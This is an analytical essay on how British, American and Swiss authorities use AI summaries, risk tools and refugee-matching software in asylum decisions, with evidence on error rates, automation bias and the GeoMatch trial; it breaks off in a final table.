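Some of these refusals reflect new rules and not a change in how judges assess danger. *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026), a post on the American immigration blog The Asylumist, attributes most of the rise to two changes affecting people who arrived at the Mexican border. Some people refused asylum still receive a lesser form of protection against removal. In January 2026 judges granted asylum in 6.4% of cases, and either asylum or one of these other protections in 11.8%.

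Disparity between judges proves that some of their decisions are wrong, but it is not evidence that a program would decide correctly. Greater agreement can even lead to more mistakes. If half the Colombians in the Miami example were refugees and the generous judge adopted her colleague's 5% grant rate, the disparity would vanish, but the minimum number of mistakes would rise from 83 to 90. A program trained to copy the strict judge would have the same effect in every court that used it.

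### What British reviewers find

In Britain, staff re-examine a sample of asylum decisions. *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025), by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, reports that 42% of the sampled decisions had "significant or fail errors" over the year to May 2025 (quoted by EIN). A decision can omit an important document and still reach the right result, so this figure does not measure how many claimants got the wrong answer.

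The Home Office scores each sampled decision from one to five, according to Thoughts on Immigration's *A quick one from me on the stats*. A one or two means minor errors at most. A three means a significant error, and a four means a more serious one, though the decision is still probably correct. A five usually means the outcome is probably wrong, but reviewers also give it for serious mistakes about matters such as safeguarding.

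*An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by Britain's borders inspector, gives the fullest breakdown. Of about 3,040 decisions sampled in the year to October 2025, 54% were satisfactory, 40% had serious errors but a correct outcome in the reviewers' opinion, and 6% scored a five. The Home Office's own analysis for the same period found 62% satisfactory, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures.

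The 6% may be too low. A reviewer who works from the file can see that a caseworker ignored a medical report, but not what the claimant would have said if asked one more question. If nobody asked the woman about her brother's market stall, a refusal based on her interview could look sound.

### Appeals

ECRE reports that British judges allowed 39.5% of the 14,117 asylum appeals they decided in 2025. About 31% of the 26,067 appeals that ended that year ended without a judge's decision because one side withdrew. In the vast majority of these, the Home Office had withdrawn its own refusal, either to grant permission to stay or to reconsider the case. According to Tuckett, when the Home Office's pre-appeal reviewers withdrew refusals in 2024, they did so in 74% of cases because the decision was incorrect or partly flawed.

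These figures are hard to reconcile with an error rate of 6%, even though that rate covers grants as well as refusals. The Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* gives a grant rate of 42% for 2025, so about 58 in every 100 claimants were refused. The National Audit Office reports that 68% of people refused in 2024–25 appealed, though the Home Office warns that its appeal data are unreliable. At that rate, about 39 of the 58 would appeal, and if judges allowed 39.5% of those appeals, they would reverse about 16 of the original 100 decisions.

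Not all of those 16 would be mistakes by the first official. By the time of the hearing, a claimant may have found new documents, the danger in her country may have grown or the government may have changed its policy. Appeals also miss some wrongful refusals, because nearly a third of the people refused did not appeal, and most of those who did could not find a legal aid lawyer. The rate of successful appeals is therefore strong evidence that there is a problem, but it doesn't reliably show how large the problem is.

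### The check on 47 grants

Officials also make mistakes in claimants' favour. In August and September 2025, the Home Office's Chief Casework Team checked 47 grants of asylum and found that 37 had too little evidence for a decision. Tuckett, who covers this check in one paragraph of his inspection report, describes the 37 grants as "likely to be incorrect".

The team took the 47 from 348 grants across all the decision-making units. Tuckett does not explain how the team chose them, or where the 348 came from. Britain grants asylum to many thousands of people a year, so the 348 were presumably also a selection. If the team was looking for doubtful cases, a high failure rate would be unsurprising. Even if it picked the 47 at random, the result would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points and would apply only to the 348.

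Tuckett calls it a "limited exercise" and says only what its result would suggest if other checks found the same. Zur Zeit, an Austrian weekly, left out that condition and reported that 80% of about 34,500 British grants were probably wrong.

Insufficient evidence also differs from evidence that someone is not a refugee. An interviewer who rushes may fail to record facts that would justify granting asylum to someone who could face torture at home. Poor record-keeping could also explain some of the gaps. Tuckett's inspectors examined 102 cases of their own and found 11 that had gone through a streamlined process, many of them without a note explaining the decision. The Home Office replied that it had recorded the reasons elsewhere in its computer system.

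### Telling truth from lies

Many claims depend on whether an official believes the claimant, and people are poor at detecting lies. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments in which people judged whether strangers were lying, without special equipment or training. Participants were right 54% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly accepted 61% of true statements but recognised only 47% of lies. People whose jobs involve judging honesty did no better than others.

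Suppose 700 of 1,000 claimants are truthful and an official relies on impressions of this quality. She would disbelieve 273 truthful people and 141 liars. Of the people she disbelieved, 66% would be telling the truth, compared with 70% of all claimants, so her disbelief would be almost no help in identifying liars.

An asylum official should do better than the people in these experiments, because she can ask questions and check the answers against country information. They could usually only watch or listen to a stranger. The findings are evidence against relying on a claimant's manner, and so against the idea that an examiner can see fear or honesty in a face, but not against careful questioning.

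Better lie detection would also leave many bad refusals in place. Bookey and Henderson (2025) cite research by Karen Musalo and others, who found that disbelief was not among American immigration judges' most common reasons for refusing asylum. The judges often read the law too restrictively, and the researchers also found "patterns of incompetence and bias".

### Memory after trauma

Officials often treat a change in a claimant's story as a sign of lying. Jane Herlihy, Peter Scragg and Stuart Turner tested this assumption in *Discrepancies in Autobiographical Memories* (2002). They interviewed 43 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia twice, weeks or months apart, about one traumatic event and one non-traumatic event. The refugees already had permission to stay in Britain, so they had no obvious reason to invent anything.

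Their accounts still often changed, more in peripheral details than in central ones. Among people with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, accounts differed more when the interviews were further apart.

An asylum seeker's account can change between interviews for ordinary reasons. People partly rebuild a memory each time they recall it, and someone in danger tends to concentrate on the threat. A man may remember the gun clearly but not whether there were four soldiers or five. If an interviewer insists on a number, the man may guess, and guess differently the next time.

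Asylum procedures create many opportunities for discrepancies between an applicant's accounts. Between October 2024 and June 2025, 17.74% of completed British asylum interviews had to be followed by another, and appeals now take about 60 weeks to reach a hearing, according to EIN. A second interview meant to make up for a poor first one also gives officials another account to check for contradictions.

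A discrepancy in a claimant's account is useful evidence of lying only if discrepancies are much more common in false accounts than in truthful ones. Suppose that 70% of claimants are truthful, and that discrepancies appear in 60% of truthful accounts and 80% of false ones. An official who notices a discrepancy should then lower her estimate that the claimant is truthful from 70% to 64%. A contradiction about the central event may justify a larger adjustment, especially if the claimant cannot explain it when asked. But interviewers do not always ask. ECRE reports that a UNHCR audit of British asylum interviews found failures to clarify inconsistencies and establish key facts.

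If officials keep treating discrepancies as lies, an AI system that flags every discrepancy could give them more reasons to refuse truthful people. It could help if officials instead used its list to decide what to ask.

### Better interviews and training

British officials seem to have made better decisions in the recent past. From July 2019 to December 2020, the Home Office met its target of 75% satisfactory decisions in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others. It changed its scoring method in 2022, so these results are only roughly comparable with the 54% figure. But interviews had no time limit in the earlier period, and only 2.1% needed a follow-up interview.

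In 2023 the Home Office introduced a two-hour interview. About four in five caseworkers who answered the inspectors' survey said this was too short, and the inspectors found that some interviewers had asked claimants to limit their answers. The Home Office replied that since November 2024 it had allowed up to three hours where necessary. It could test whether longer interviews improve decisions by giving them to some claimants at random and comparing the two groups' results in quality checks and appeals.

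Training could also help, but only if caseworkers stay long enough to use it. In 2023 the Home Office quickly hired more than 800 caseworkers without testing candidates for the skills the job requires, such as analysing evidence. In the inspectors' survey, 44% of caseworkers said they had received no mentoring. Staff left at an annual rate of 42.2%, typically after about 11 months.

Caseworkers who stay in the job seldom learn from their mistakes. The National Audit Office found no formal system for learning from successful appeals, and after the Home Office changed computer systems, it could not tell its decision-making units the outcomes of appeals against their decisions. The Home Office has accepted Tuckett's recommendation to build in such feedback, according to EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published*. Caseworkers would learn mostly about wrongful refusals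 from this feedback, because people who are granted asylum have no reason to appeal.

### Lawyers, quotas and second readers

Schoenholtz and colleagues found that having a lawyer strongly affected a claimant's chance of getting asylum in the United States. Some of this difference may arise because lawyers choose stronger cases. But a lawyer can also obtain a medical report, or notice that an interpreter has wrongly converted a date from the Iranian calendar. A lawyer will also argue against the official's theory of the case, which a more consistent algorithm would not do.

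Governments could reduce disparity directly by requiring judges to grant similar shares of claims, but two judges who each granted 40% of claims might still choose different people. Schoenholtz and colleagues do not recommend such quotas, and favour better training and a more independent appeal. Stephen Legomsky, an American immigration scholar who replied to their study, argued that some inconsistency has to be tolerated. *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that he warned against drastic cures. His warning applies equally to a government that adopts software mainly to make decisions uniform.

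Requiring a second official to agree before a claim is refused is a more promising safeguard. Suppose each official wrongly refuses 10 in every 100 refugees and wrongly recognises 10 in every 100 other claimants. If the two officials' mistakes are unrelated, wrongful refusals fall from 10 to 1 and wrongful grants rise from 10 to 19. With equal numbers of refugees and other claimants, the change therefore prevents nine wrongful refusals for every nine wrongful grants it adds. This is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is the worse mistake, if the extra staff time is affordable.

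Adding a second caseworker helps less if both caseworkers make the same mistakes, which is likely when they read the same poor transcript. The same is true when an officer uses age-estimation software and both make the same mistakes. The second caseworker would be more useful if she could speak to the claimant again and had not seen the first decision.

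## Whether officials still decide when AI prepares the file

A British caseworker who signs a refusal has legally decided the claim, even if she relied on an AI summary of the interview. To have decided it in a fuller sense, she must be able to correct for errors in the summary. For example, if it omits the fact that should have won the case, she must be able to find that fact and change her mind. There is little evidence on whether caseworkers do this, although Britain now uses such summaries throughout its asylum system.

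### What the two tools produce

The Home Office uses a program called Asylum Case Summarisation to summarise interview transcripts. Asylum Policy Search, its chat tool for country information, draws on the ministry's country notes and its answers to earlier research requests. The search tool reached all caseworkers in July 2025, and the summarising tool followed on 27 April 2026.

Open Rights Group identifies the model behind both tools as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and the Home Office uses through Microsoft's cloud service. The ministry has referred only to "a Large Language Model", according to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that it will retire GPT-4 in January. If that includes the Home Office's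 version, the existing test results will describe a model the ministry no longer uses. A newer model might write better summaries, but the ministry would have to test it to find out.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tried out the summarising tool in two offices between May and October 2024. Sixty caseworkers used it in the first eight-week period and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without it in each. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Caseworkers with summaries spent on average 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

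The search tool had its own pilot in two other offices, where 50 caseworkers using it logged 270 cases and 30 working without it logged 214. The tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The two groups had a similar mix of nationalities and types of claim, so easier cases probably do not explain the saving. The evaluation does not show that the groups in the summary pilot were similar in this way. In both pilots the caseworkers reported their own times, and the ministry chose the offices because they were available.

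Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group to see whether the tools affected their quality. They upheld similar proportions, and the Home Office concluded that the tools had made decisions neither better nor worse. It did not publish the sample sizes. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 cases logged in the summary pilot, they could not have distinguished a difference between the groups from chance unless it was at least about 11 percentage points. A tool could easily have caused one extra wrongful refusal in every fifty cases without the review detecting it.

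The reviewers recorded their verdicts in Calibre, the ministry's system for scoring casework, and those verdicts are not very reliable. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the scoring specialists' work. Tuckett records that only 28% of these checks on decisions had a satisfactory result in the year to March 2025, a period that includes the pilots.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (March 2026), a legal opinion by three barristers published by Open Rights Group, proposes a better measure. It would count how many of the material facts in a case the tool identified correctly and how many it left out. The opinion says the pilots seem to have compared only how often each group reached the same outcome. The Home Office used the word "sustained", which more probably means that reviewers upheld the decision. On either reading, the pilots did not measure which facts the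 tool left out.

Another widely repeated result is the Home Office's finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 caseworkers answered the survey, so the figure represents about six people. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing for politicians, presents it as a share of caseworkers in general. When an MP asked the government for the tools' error rates, Norris included the 23% figure in his answer, although users' doubts are not an error rate. In the same survey, 42% said the summary gave them the right amount of information. Context reported this as the share who said it gave them the correct information, which is a different and more serious claim.

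The Home Office also interviewed 11 of the caseworkers, and none thought that a summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence, because a caseworker misled by a summary would not know it.

### The faulty summaries that caseworkers never saw

In the pilot, technical specialists checked each summary before it reached a caseworker. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. This protected the claimants, but it also means the pilot cannot show what caseworkers do with a faulty summary.

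A ministry could hardly provide this protection for every claim, because a specialist has to read the transcript to know what a summary has left out. If that takes her as long as it took caseworkers without the tool, she spends about 72 minutes to save a caseworker 23 minutes.

The Home Office could study the danger without putting any claimant at risk by using an invented interview modelled on the claim about the closed market stall. Half the caseworkers would receive an accurate summary and half one that omitted the stall. Researchers would count how many in each group discussed the stall in their decisions. If the groups did equally well, caseworkers would be reading the transcript closely enough to make up for the omission.

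The barristers list several errors that could occur in such an experiment. Language models can neglect the middle of a long text, misread ambiguous words or miss what a speaker implies. They also tend to be less accurate about cultures that English-language texts describe poorly. The supporting research concerns language models in general, and nobody has shown how often the British tool makes each mistake. But if the tool also neglects the middle of long texts, it could miss the worst part of a claimant's story when she approaches it slowly and describes it halfway through a long interview.

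### Checks since the rollout

Since April 2026, specialists have checked a sample of summaries instead of every one. Illingworth reports that of 203 sampled summaries, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, but gives no result for the other 19. Summaries that fail or raise a concern go to a second review. Specialists examined 56 at that stage, and 30 failed, about 15% of the whole sample.

The two checks applied different tests, so the increase from 9% to 22% does not show that the tool's error rate rose. In the pilot, specialists could remove a summary because it was inaccurate or because information was missing. Under the later rules, a summary fails if the reviewer considers it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it a score of 2 or below for factual consistency. Reviewers also score relevance, which covers whether the summary omitted the most important facts, but a summary cannot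 fail because of a poor relevance score alone.

A summary that left out the market stall might therefore have failed in the pilot and passed in 2026. The reverse might have happened to a summary that was accurate but too badly organised to be useful. The reviewers and the cases also changed, so the figures cannot show whether the tool got better or worse.

The later result is serious on its own. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, probably between 16% and 28% of all summaries would fail a first review. Even by the second-stage figure, specialists rejected about one summary in seven. In the pilot, they caught these summaries before anyone used them. Now caseworkers have to notice the faults themselves in any summary that specialists do not check.

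The campaigners' estimate that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries is less certain. It divides the 203 summaries checked by roughly 70,000, the number of cases the Home Office would handle in four months. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, and the tool may not produce one every time staff handle a case, so the true share may be higher.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. That low number may be only weak evidence that bad summaries are rare. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, a notice from Britain's data regulator, describes another Home Office system, a border watch list launched in 2024 without an effective way to report wrong records. Some staff may not have reported errors because they did not know how. The ministry gave border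 officers a temporary reporting system in October 2025, and by March 2026 they had raised more than 6,500 incidents and around 5,000 incorrect records had been removed.

The search tool is now checked less than the summaries. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that experts were still testing it, but the Electronic Immigration Network reports that his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had ended. In the pilot, 79% of the 39 caseworkers who answered the survey were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately. But a caseworker who uses the tool because she has not read a note is poorly placed to judge whether the tool represents it accurately.

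Tuckett's inspectors found that the search tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied". In their July 2025 survey, about 137 caseworkers gave an opinion on the AI tools they had used, which for most of them included the search tool. Just over half agreed that the tools were accurate and relevant, and 40% agreed that they had become more productive by using them. Outsiders can catch the search tool's errors more easily than errors in the interview summary, because a claimant's lawyer can compare the public country notes with a refusal letter but never sees the summary.

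### What the 23 minutes consist of

Ministers say that the AI summary saves 23 minutes and that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth finds these claims hard to reconcile, because the saving came from spending less time reviewing the transcript. He concludes that the saving exists "to the extent that the summary replaces the record".

The argument is strong, but a summary could save time without replacing the transcript, because a caseworker who already knows the outline of a story can read all of it faster. If she knows from the summary that the claim concerns threats from a militia, she can move quickly through the pages about the journey to Britain. But she will then read fastest where the summary gave her least reason to slow down, and she could miss a detail on those pages, such as the market stall.

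In the inspectors' survey, 73% of caseworkers said they always or often worked under the "interview-decide" model, in which the person who conducts the interview also decides the claim. Such a caseworker has already heard the whole account, so the summary may only save her from going back over it. Users in the pilot did describe it as a refresher. This is much less worrying than someone who did not conduct the interview relying on the summary, provided she still remembers the interview. If weeks have passed and she has interviewed thirty other people, the summary may largely determine what she remembers.

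Caseworkers gave the transcript about a third less time, if their own records are accurate, but the 23 minutes do not prove that anyone skipped a page. The ministry has published nothing to show which parts received less attention. It could find out by recording which pages caseworkers open and for how long. The barristers recommend an audit trail of this kind, along with technical measures that make caseworkers view the original evidence.

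The barristers also complained that they could find no clear guidance requiring caseworkers to consider all the original material. Norris's statement in April that caseworkers must read all the evidence partly answers this. He added that quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered every document submitted. But a reviewer can't tell from a decision that mentions the transcript whether the caseworker read all of it. Alsherif and Deen maintain that caseworkers do not have to verify a summary against its source. They and Norris may both be correct, since a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it line by line with the summary.

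Her working conditions make her less likely to do so. In July 2025 the Home Office raised its productivity targets. Of the 252 caseworkers who answered the inspectors that month, 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level, and 84% thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work.

A tool that only indexed the transcript would reduce this conflict. The barristers suggest labels marking, for example, the paragraphs that describe torture. The caseworker would then read the claimant's own words rather than a summary, though the index could still miss a paragraph. The pilot's designers left source references out of the summaries to keep the software simple, and some users said this reduced the time they saved.

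### Chatbots that the Home Office did not approve

Home Office staff got Microsoft's Copilot at about the same time as the search tool, but they may not use it in asylum interviews or decisions. Tuckett's inspectors found evidence that staff had still used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases.

Improper use of AI by caseworkers may have been fairly common. In the inspectors' survey, 38 of 252 caseworkers (15%) said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones as part of an interview or decision. The published results do not show which tools they used or for what, so some of these uses may have been harmless. But the survey may also have undercounted improper use, because caseworkers had a reason not to admit it.

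A chatbot that drafts a refusal letter can affect a decision more directly than a summary does. A caseworker might choose the outcome on a vague impression and let the chatbot supply the reasons. The letter would then not record why she refused the claim, although the claimant and the appeal judge have to treat it as if it did. The chatbot might also invent evidence. According to a WIRED account relayed by Bot Mutiny, a British judge accused the Home Office in July 2026 of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a Moroccan woman and her child. The account does not identify the tool.

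Open Rights Group wants both official tools suspended. That would stop the errors they cause, but caseworkers would still have targets to meet, and without an approved summary they could paste the transcript into a chatbot that nobody monitors. A suspension would need to come with checks on how staff write their letters and enough time for them to read.

### What claimants know and can correct

An asylum seeker may correct the record of her interview, but she never sees the summary the software makes from it. Turley wrote in August 2026 that claimants "are not specifically told AI has been used in the consideration of their claim".

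The barristers think this is probably unlawful. They argue that fairness gives claimants a right to know that the ministry is using AI and how, and to see what the tools have written. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes them as saying the right is strongest for the interview summary, because the claimant is well placed to correct it. They also warn that a refusal could be unlawful if the caseworker relied on a summary that contained a material error or left out relevant evidence. An inaccurate summary could also breach data-protection law.

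A campaign group commissioned the opinion, and no court has yet tested its conclusions. The barristers relied on public information and wrote before the summarising tool went into general use. Their view may still help claimants challenge decisions, but claimants who do not know that a summary exists have little reason to question it.

Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* quotes the ministry's reply that "AI will not decide asylum claims" and will support the trained officials who do. This does not address whether claimants should know about the tools or see the summaries. The ministry could argue that a summary resembles a caseworker's private notes, which claimants do not normally see. But a caseworker takes those notes at an interview she attends. If somebody else conducted the interview, she may know the claimant's story only through the summary, and the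 ministry's own specialists have rejected many summaries.

The claimant can spot an omission more easily than anyone else, since she knows what she said and why it matters. But she may need an interpreter to read the English summary back to her, and if that took half an hour, it would use up all the time the tool had saved. Sending the summary to her lawyer would be quicker but would not help claimants without one. Her corrections could also harm her if officials treated them as a change in her story, so the ministry would have to record them as corrections to the software's work.

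Outsiders cannot yet examine the tools. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a June ruling by the data regulator, allowed the ministry to withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots. The regulator is now investigating a separate refusal to explain how staff learned to use the tools and how they use them. No independent inspection had taken place by October 2026. Later that month the borders inspector asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing topics for the following year, but would not confirm that the tools were among them. The Home Office says it will publish updated evaluations.

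### Experiments on automation bias

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually told them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to flag an event, they missed it 41% of the time, although the instruments showed it. Students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. A caseworker who relies on an AI-written interview summary faces a similar risk, because a fact missing from the summary is still in the transcript but nothing prompts the caseworker to look for it.

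Ben Green applied such findings to government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. He also argued that the promise of oversight can let an agency adopt a faulty tool and blame the person who failed to correct it. Green would require an agency to show that people can oversee a tool effectively before the agency adopts it. The British pilot could not have met this requirement, because the caseworkers had no faulty summaries to catch.

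People do not always defer to machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, but the researchers did not find this effect again when they tested civil servants. If some officials do behave this way, a caseworker who already suspects that a claimant is an economic migrant may accept a summary that emphasises his search for work and question one that emphasises his arrest.

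More recent experiments have used language models. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The advice came from GPT-4o, which Britain reportedly uses for asylum work. But the doctors were reading a proposed diagnosis, and a summary of an asylum case that omits a fact may be harder to question because it proposes no decision.

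Asking people to correct a machine can also discourage them from finding its mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025) tested this with 2,784 participants who reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably. A caseworker who has to email an inbox about each bad summary similarly makes more work for herself when she finds one, and her targets do not reward that work.

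Explanations from the software do not always help either. In a review of 35 studies, which the barristers cite as evidence of automation bias, Romeo and Conti (2025) found that complicated or misleading explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff. Turnover among British caseworkers is so high that many who use the tools have had little time to learn what a good summary should contain.

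These experiments show that a person can have the evidence, the authority to disagree and even some training, and still make a mistake she would have avoided without the machine. None of them involved asylum officials reading summaries of real interviews.

### How American officers overrode a detention tool

Officials can also reject a tool's advice, but doing so does not necessarily protect the people they are judging. Around 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that detains and deports migrants, introduced a computer program called the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide. An officer entered facts such as a person's criminal record, family ties and illnesses. The program estimated whether the person was dangerous or likely to abscond, then recommended detention or release, or referred the case to a supervisor. Officers could reject the recommendation.

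Reformers had hoped that the program would reduce unnecessary detention. Kate Evans and Robert Koulish's *Manipulating Risk* (2020) describes how officers resisted recommendations to release people, and how ICE repeatedly changed the program's rules in favour of detention. In 2018 Reuters reported that ICE had removed the release recommendation the year before, although the program still calculated each person's risk.

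According to a 2020 lawsuit by the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, ICE's New York City office released about 47% of the people it rated as low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and about 3% over the following two years. The change to the software may not explain the whole fall, because the new administration also wanted more detention and officers may have followed its wishes even without the change.

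Swiss officers followed a placement algorithm's suggestions 97% of the time, while American officers often rejected recommendations to release detainees. Officials who almost always agree with a tool may not be checking it, but frequent rejections do not show that they are using their discretion well. To interpret either pattern, an outsider would need to know which recommendations officials rejected and what happened to the people concerned.

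The American officers could always override the program. Before it was changed in 2017, they had to go against its advice to detain someone it would have released, whereas afterwards they had to go against it to release that person. The Home Office could make a similar change to its summarising tool by rewriting the prompt, the model's written instructions on what to include. If the prompt put contradictions before evidence of danger, caseworkers would see a less favourable picture of every claimant, though they would still sign each decision themselves. The Home Office has refused to publish its current prompt.

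## Whether placement and aid differ from granting refuge

After a state recognises a refugee, officials still have to decide where she will live. If she remains in a poor host country, an aid agency may have to decide whether her family receives cash. Software looks easier to justify for these decisions than for asylum claims, which lack reliable outcomes to learn from. An employment register shows who found work after a placement, and a home visit can show whether a family without aid has enough to eat. Officials also make many of these decisions without speaking to the people concerned, so software may replace very little human judgement. Placing a family in the wrong town does not return them to danger, but wrongly cutting off their food aid can cause severe suffering within weeks.

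### How refugee matching works

Matching software predicts how well each refugee would do in each place, then assigns people to places. Developers build the predictive model from records of the age, sex and nationality of refugees who arrived in earlier years, where officials sent them, and whether they found work. The model estimates a new arrival's chance of having a job in each place she could go. A second program then searches for the assignment of families to places with the highest total predicted employment, without exceeding any place's quota.

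HIAS, an American resettlement agency, has used such software to place refugees since 2017. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) explains that the software keeps families together and rules out towns that lack a service the family needs, such as interpreting.

Imagine two families, each with one adult looking for work, and two towns with room for one family each.

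| Family | Chance of work in the port | Chance of work in the market town |
|---|---|---|
| Karimi | 60% | 50% |
| Demir | 55% | 20% |

Both families would be more likely to find work in the port. If the Karimis go there, the two families can expect 0.8 jobs between them (0.6 + 0.2). If the Demirs go there instead, the total is 1.05 (0.55 + 0.5), so the software sends the Demirs. The Karimis' chance of work is then ten percentage points lower than it would have been in the port, because living there raises the Demirs' chance by 35 points.

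The gain depends on some families benefiting more from the port than others. If moving there raised every family's chance of employment by 20 percentage points, the total would be the same whichever family went. Sending more refugees to places with plenty of jobs might also raise employment, but fixed quotas rule that out.

In practice the Karimis may arrive weeks before the Demirs. A program that gives each new family its best available place would fill the port too early. Ahani and colleagues found that this approach achieved about 90% of the employment possible if the agency had known about every arrival in advance. Their own method, which allows for likely future arrivals, achieved over 98%. They calculated both figures by treating the predicted chances of work as correct, so the figures measure only how well the programs assign people. *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with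 Allocation Balancing* (Bansak and Paulson, 2020) presents the rule that Switzerland later tested, which simulates future arrivals many times and picks the place least likely to look like a mistake in hindsight.

### The Swiss trial

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) reports what appears to be the first randomised trial of refugee matching. The researchers worked with the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration, which used their GeoMatch tool to place people in the country's 26 cantons between January 2020 and June 2023. The analysis covers 2,000 cases, each a single person or a family. Everyone already had refugee status or a lesser form of protection, and the law did not tie them to a particular canton.

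A computer randomly assigned each case to one of two equal groups. In one group the placement officer saw the canton GeoMatch had chosen, and in the other a canton drawn at random from the available places. The screen looked the same either way, and neither officers nor refugees knew which kind of recommendation they had received. The groups had separate but identical quotas for cantons and nationalities, so GeoMatch could only change who went where and could not improve its results by sending more people to Zurich.

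The main measure was the share of months that adults worked during their first three years. It was 22.3% in the comparison group and 2.2 percentage points higher with GeoMatch, or about 24 extra days of work over three years. The 95% confidence interval, 0.05 to 4.33 points, only just excludes zero. When the researchers counted each adult separately instead of averaging within families, the estimate fell to 1.95 points and the interval included zero.

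Some other results look stronger. Three years after placement, at least one adult had a job in 47.7% of the comparison cases, and the figure was 5.2 percentage points higher with GeoMatch. GeoMatch cases were also more likely to include an adult who had kept one job for at least six months. But neither measure was in the researchers' plan, and when a study examines many measures, some will usually look better than others.

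The benefit came almost entirely from people placed in 2022 and 2023, for whom the main measure rose by 3.9 points. The researchers found no detectable effect for 2020 or 2021. The pandemic is a plausible reason, since GeoMatch had learned from earlier years and many of the restaurants and hotels that usually hire refugees had closed. The researchers had warned in their plan that the pandemic might weaken the predictions, but they had not planned to compare years. The evidence that the effect differed between the two periods is also moderate, with a p-value of 0.039 after adjusting for refugees' characteristics and 0.070 without adjustment. A government deciding whether to buy the tool could treat 3.9 points as a hopeful estimate for normal times, but it should expect some disruptions too.

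GeoMatch achieved this with little information. It had data on people's age, sex, marital status, nationality and native language, but not on their education, work experience or command of a Swiss language. The nationality quotas also limited its use of some of the strongest known effects. Earlier Swiss research found that refugees placed on the side of the French–German language border where their own language was spoken worked more than twice as much over five years. Officials could send French speakers to French-speaking cantons without machine learning if the quotas allowed it.

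The people who ran the trial had also built the tool, so they had an interest in a good result. Random assignment, blinding and the use of official employment records left them less room to influence it. They registered their plan in March 2023, more than three years after the trial began but before they received the employment data. They report taking no payment from the Swiss government. A trial run by other researchers in another country would still be valuable, especially because the main result is so close to zero.

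### The winner's curse

Before the trial, the evidence for refugee matching came from simulations on old records. Researchers used a model to estimate how many past arrivals would have found work if the software had placed them. A weakness of this method is that the software picks places where its predictions are high, and some are high by mistake.

For example, suppose a refugee has a 40% chance of finding work in each of two towns, and the model's estimate for each town is ten points too high or too low at random. Three times in four, at least one estimate will be 50%, and the software will choose a town with that estimate. On average, it will predict a 45% chance of work in the town it chooses, so its choice will appear to add five points even though the refugee's chances are the same in both towns.

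*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) tested how large this error could become, using artificial refugees and 43 locations that resembled the American data. Some refugees and some locations had better prospects than others, but a given location affected every refugee's prospects equally, so no assignment could raise total employment. The usual method still estimated gains of around 60%, similar to the 22–75% in published studies. Checking the results with further models trained on resampled data did not remove the error. Such models can make the same mistake about uncommon combinations, such as a nationality that officials have rarely sent to a small town.

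Bastani and colleagues show by simulation that the usual method would have yielded large estimated gains from the matching tools whether or not those gains were real. They say this does not prove the tools ineffective.

The developers replied in May 2026 with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They looked at the actual employment of past refugees whom the agency had happened to send to the place the software would have picked, and gave more weight to rare placements. If a town had received 2% of refugees, for instance, each match there would count as fifty people. This method avoids the winner's curse, but there are few such matches, so the results are very uncertain. The table compares some of these estimates with the Swiss results.

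| Setting | Basis of the estimate | Employment without matching | Gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
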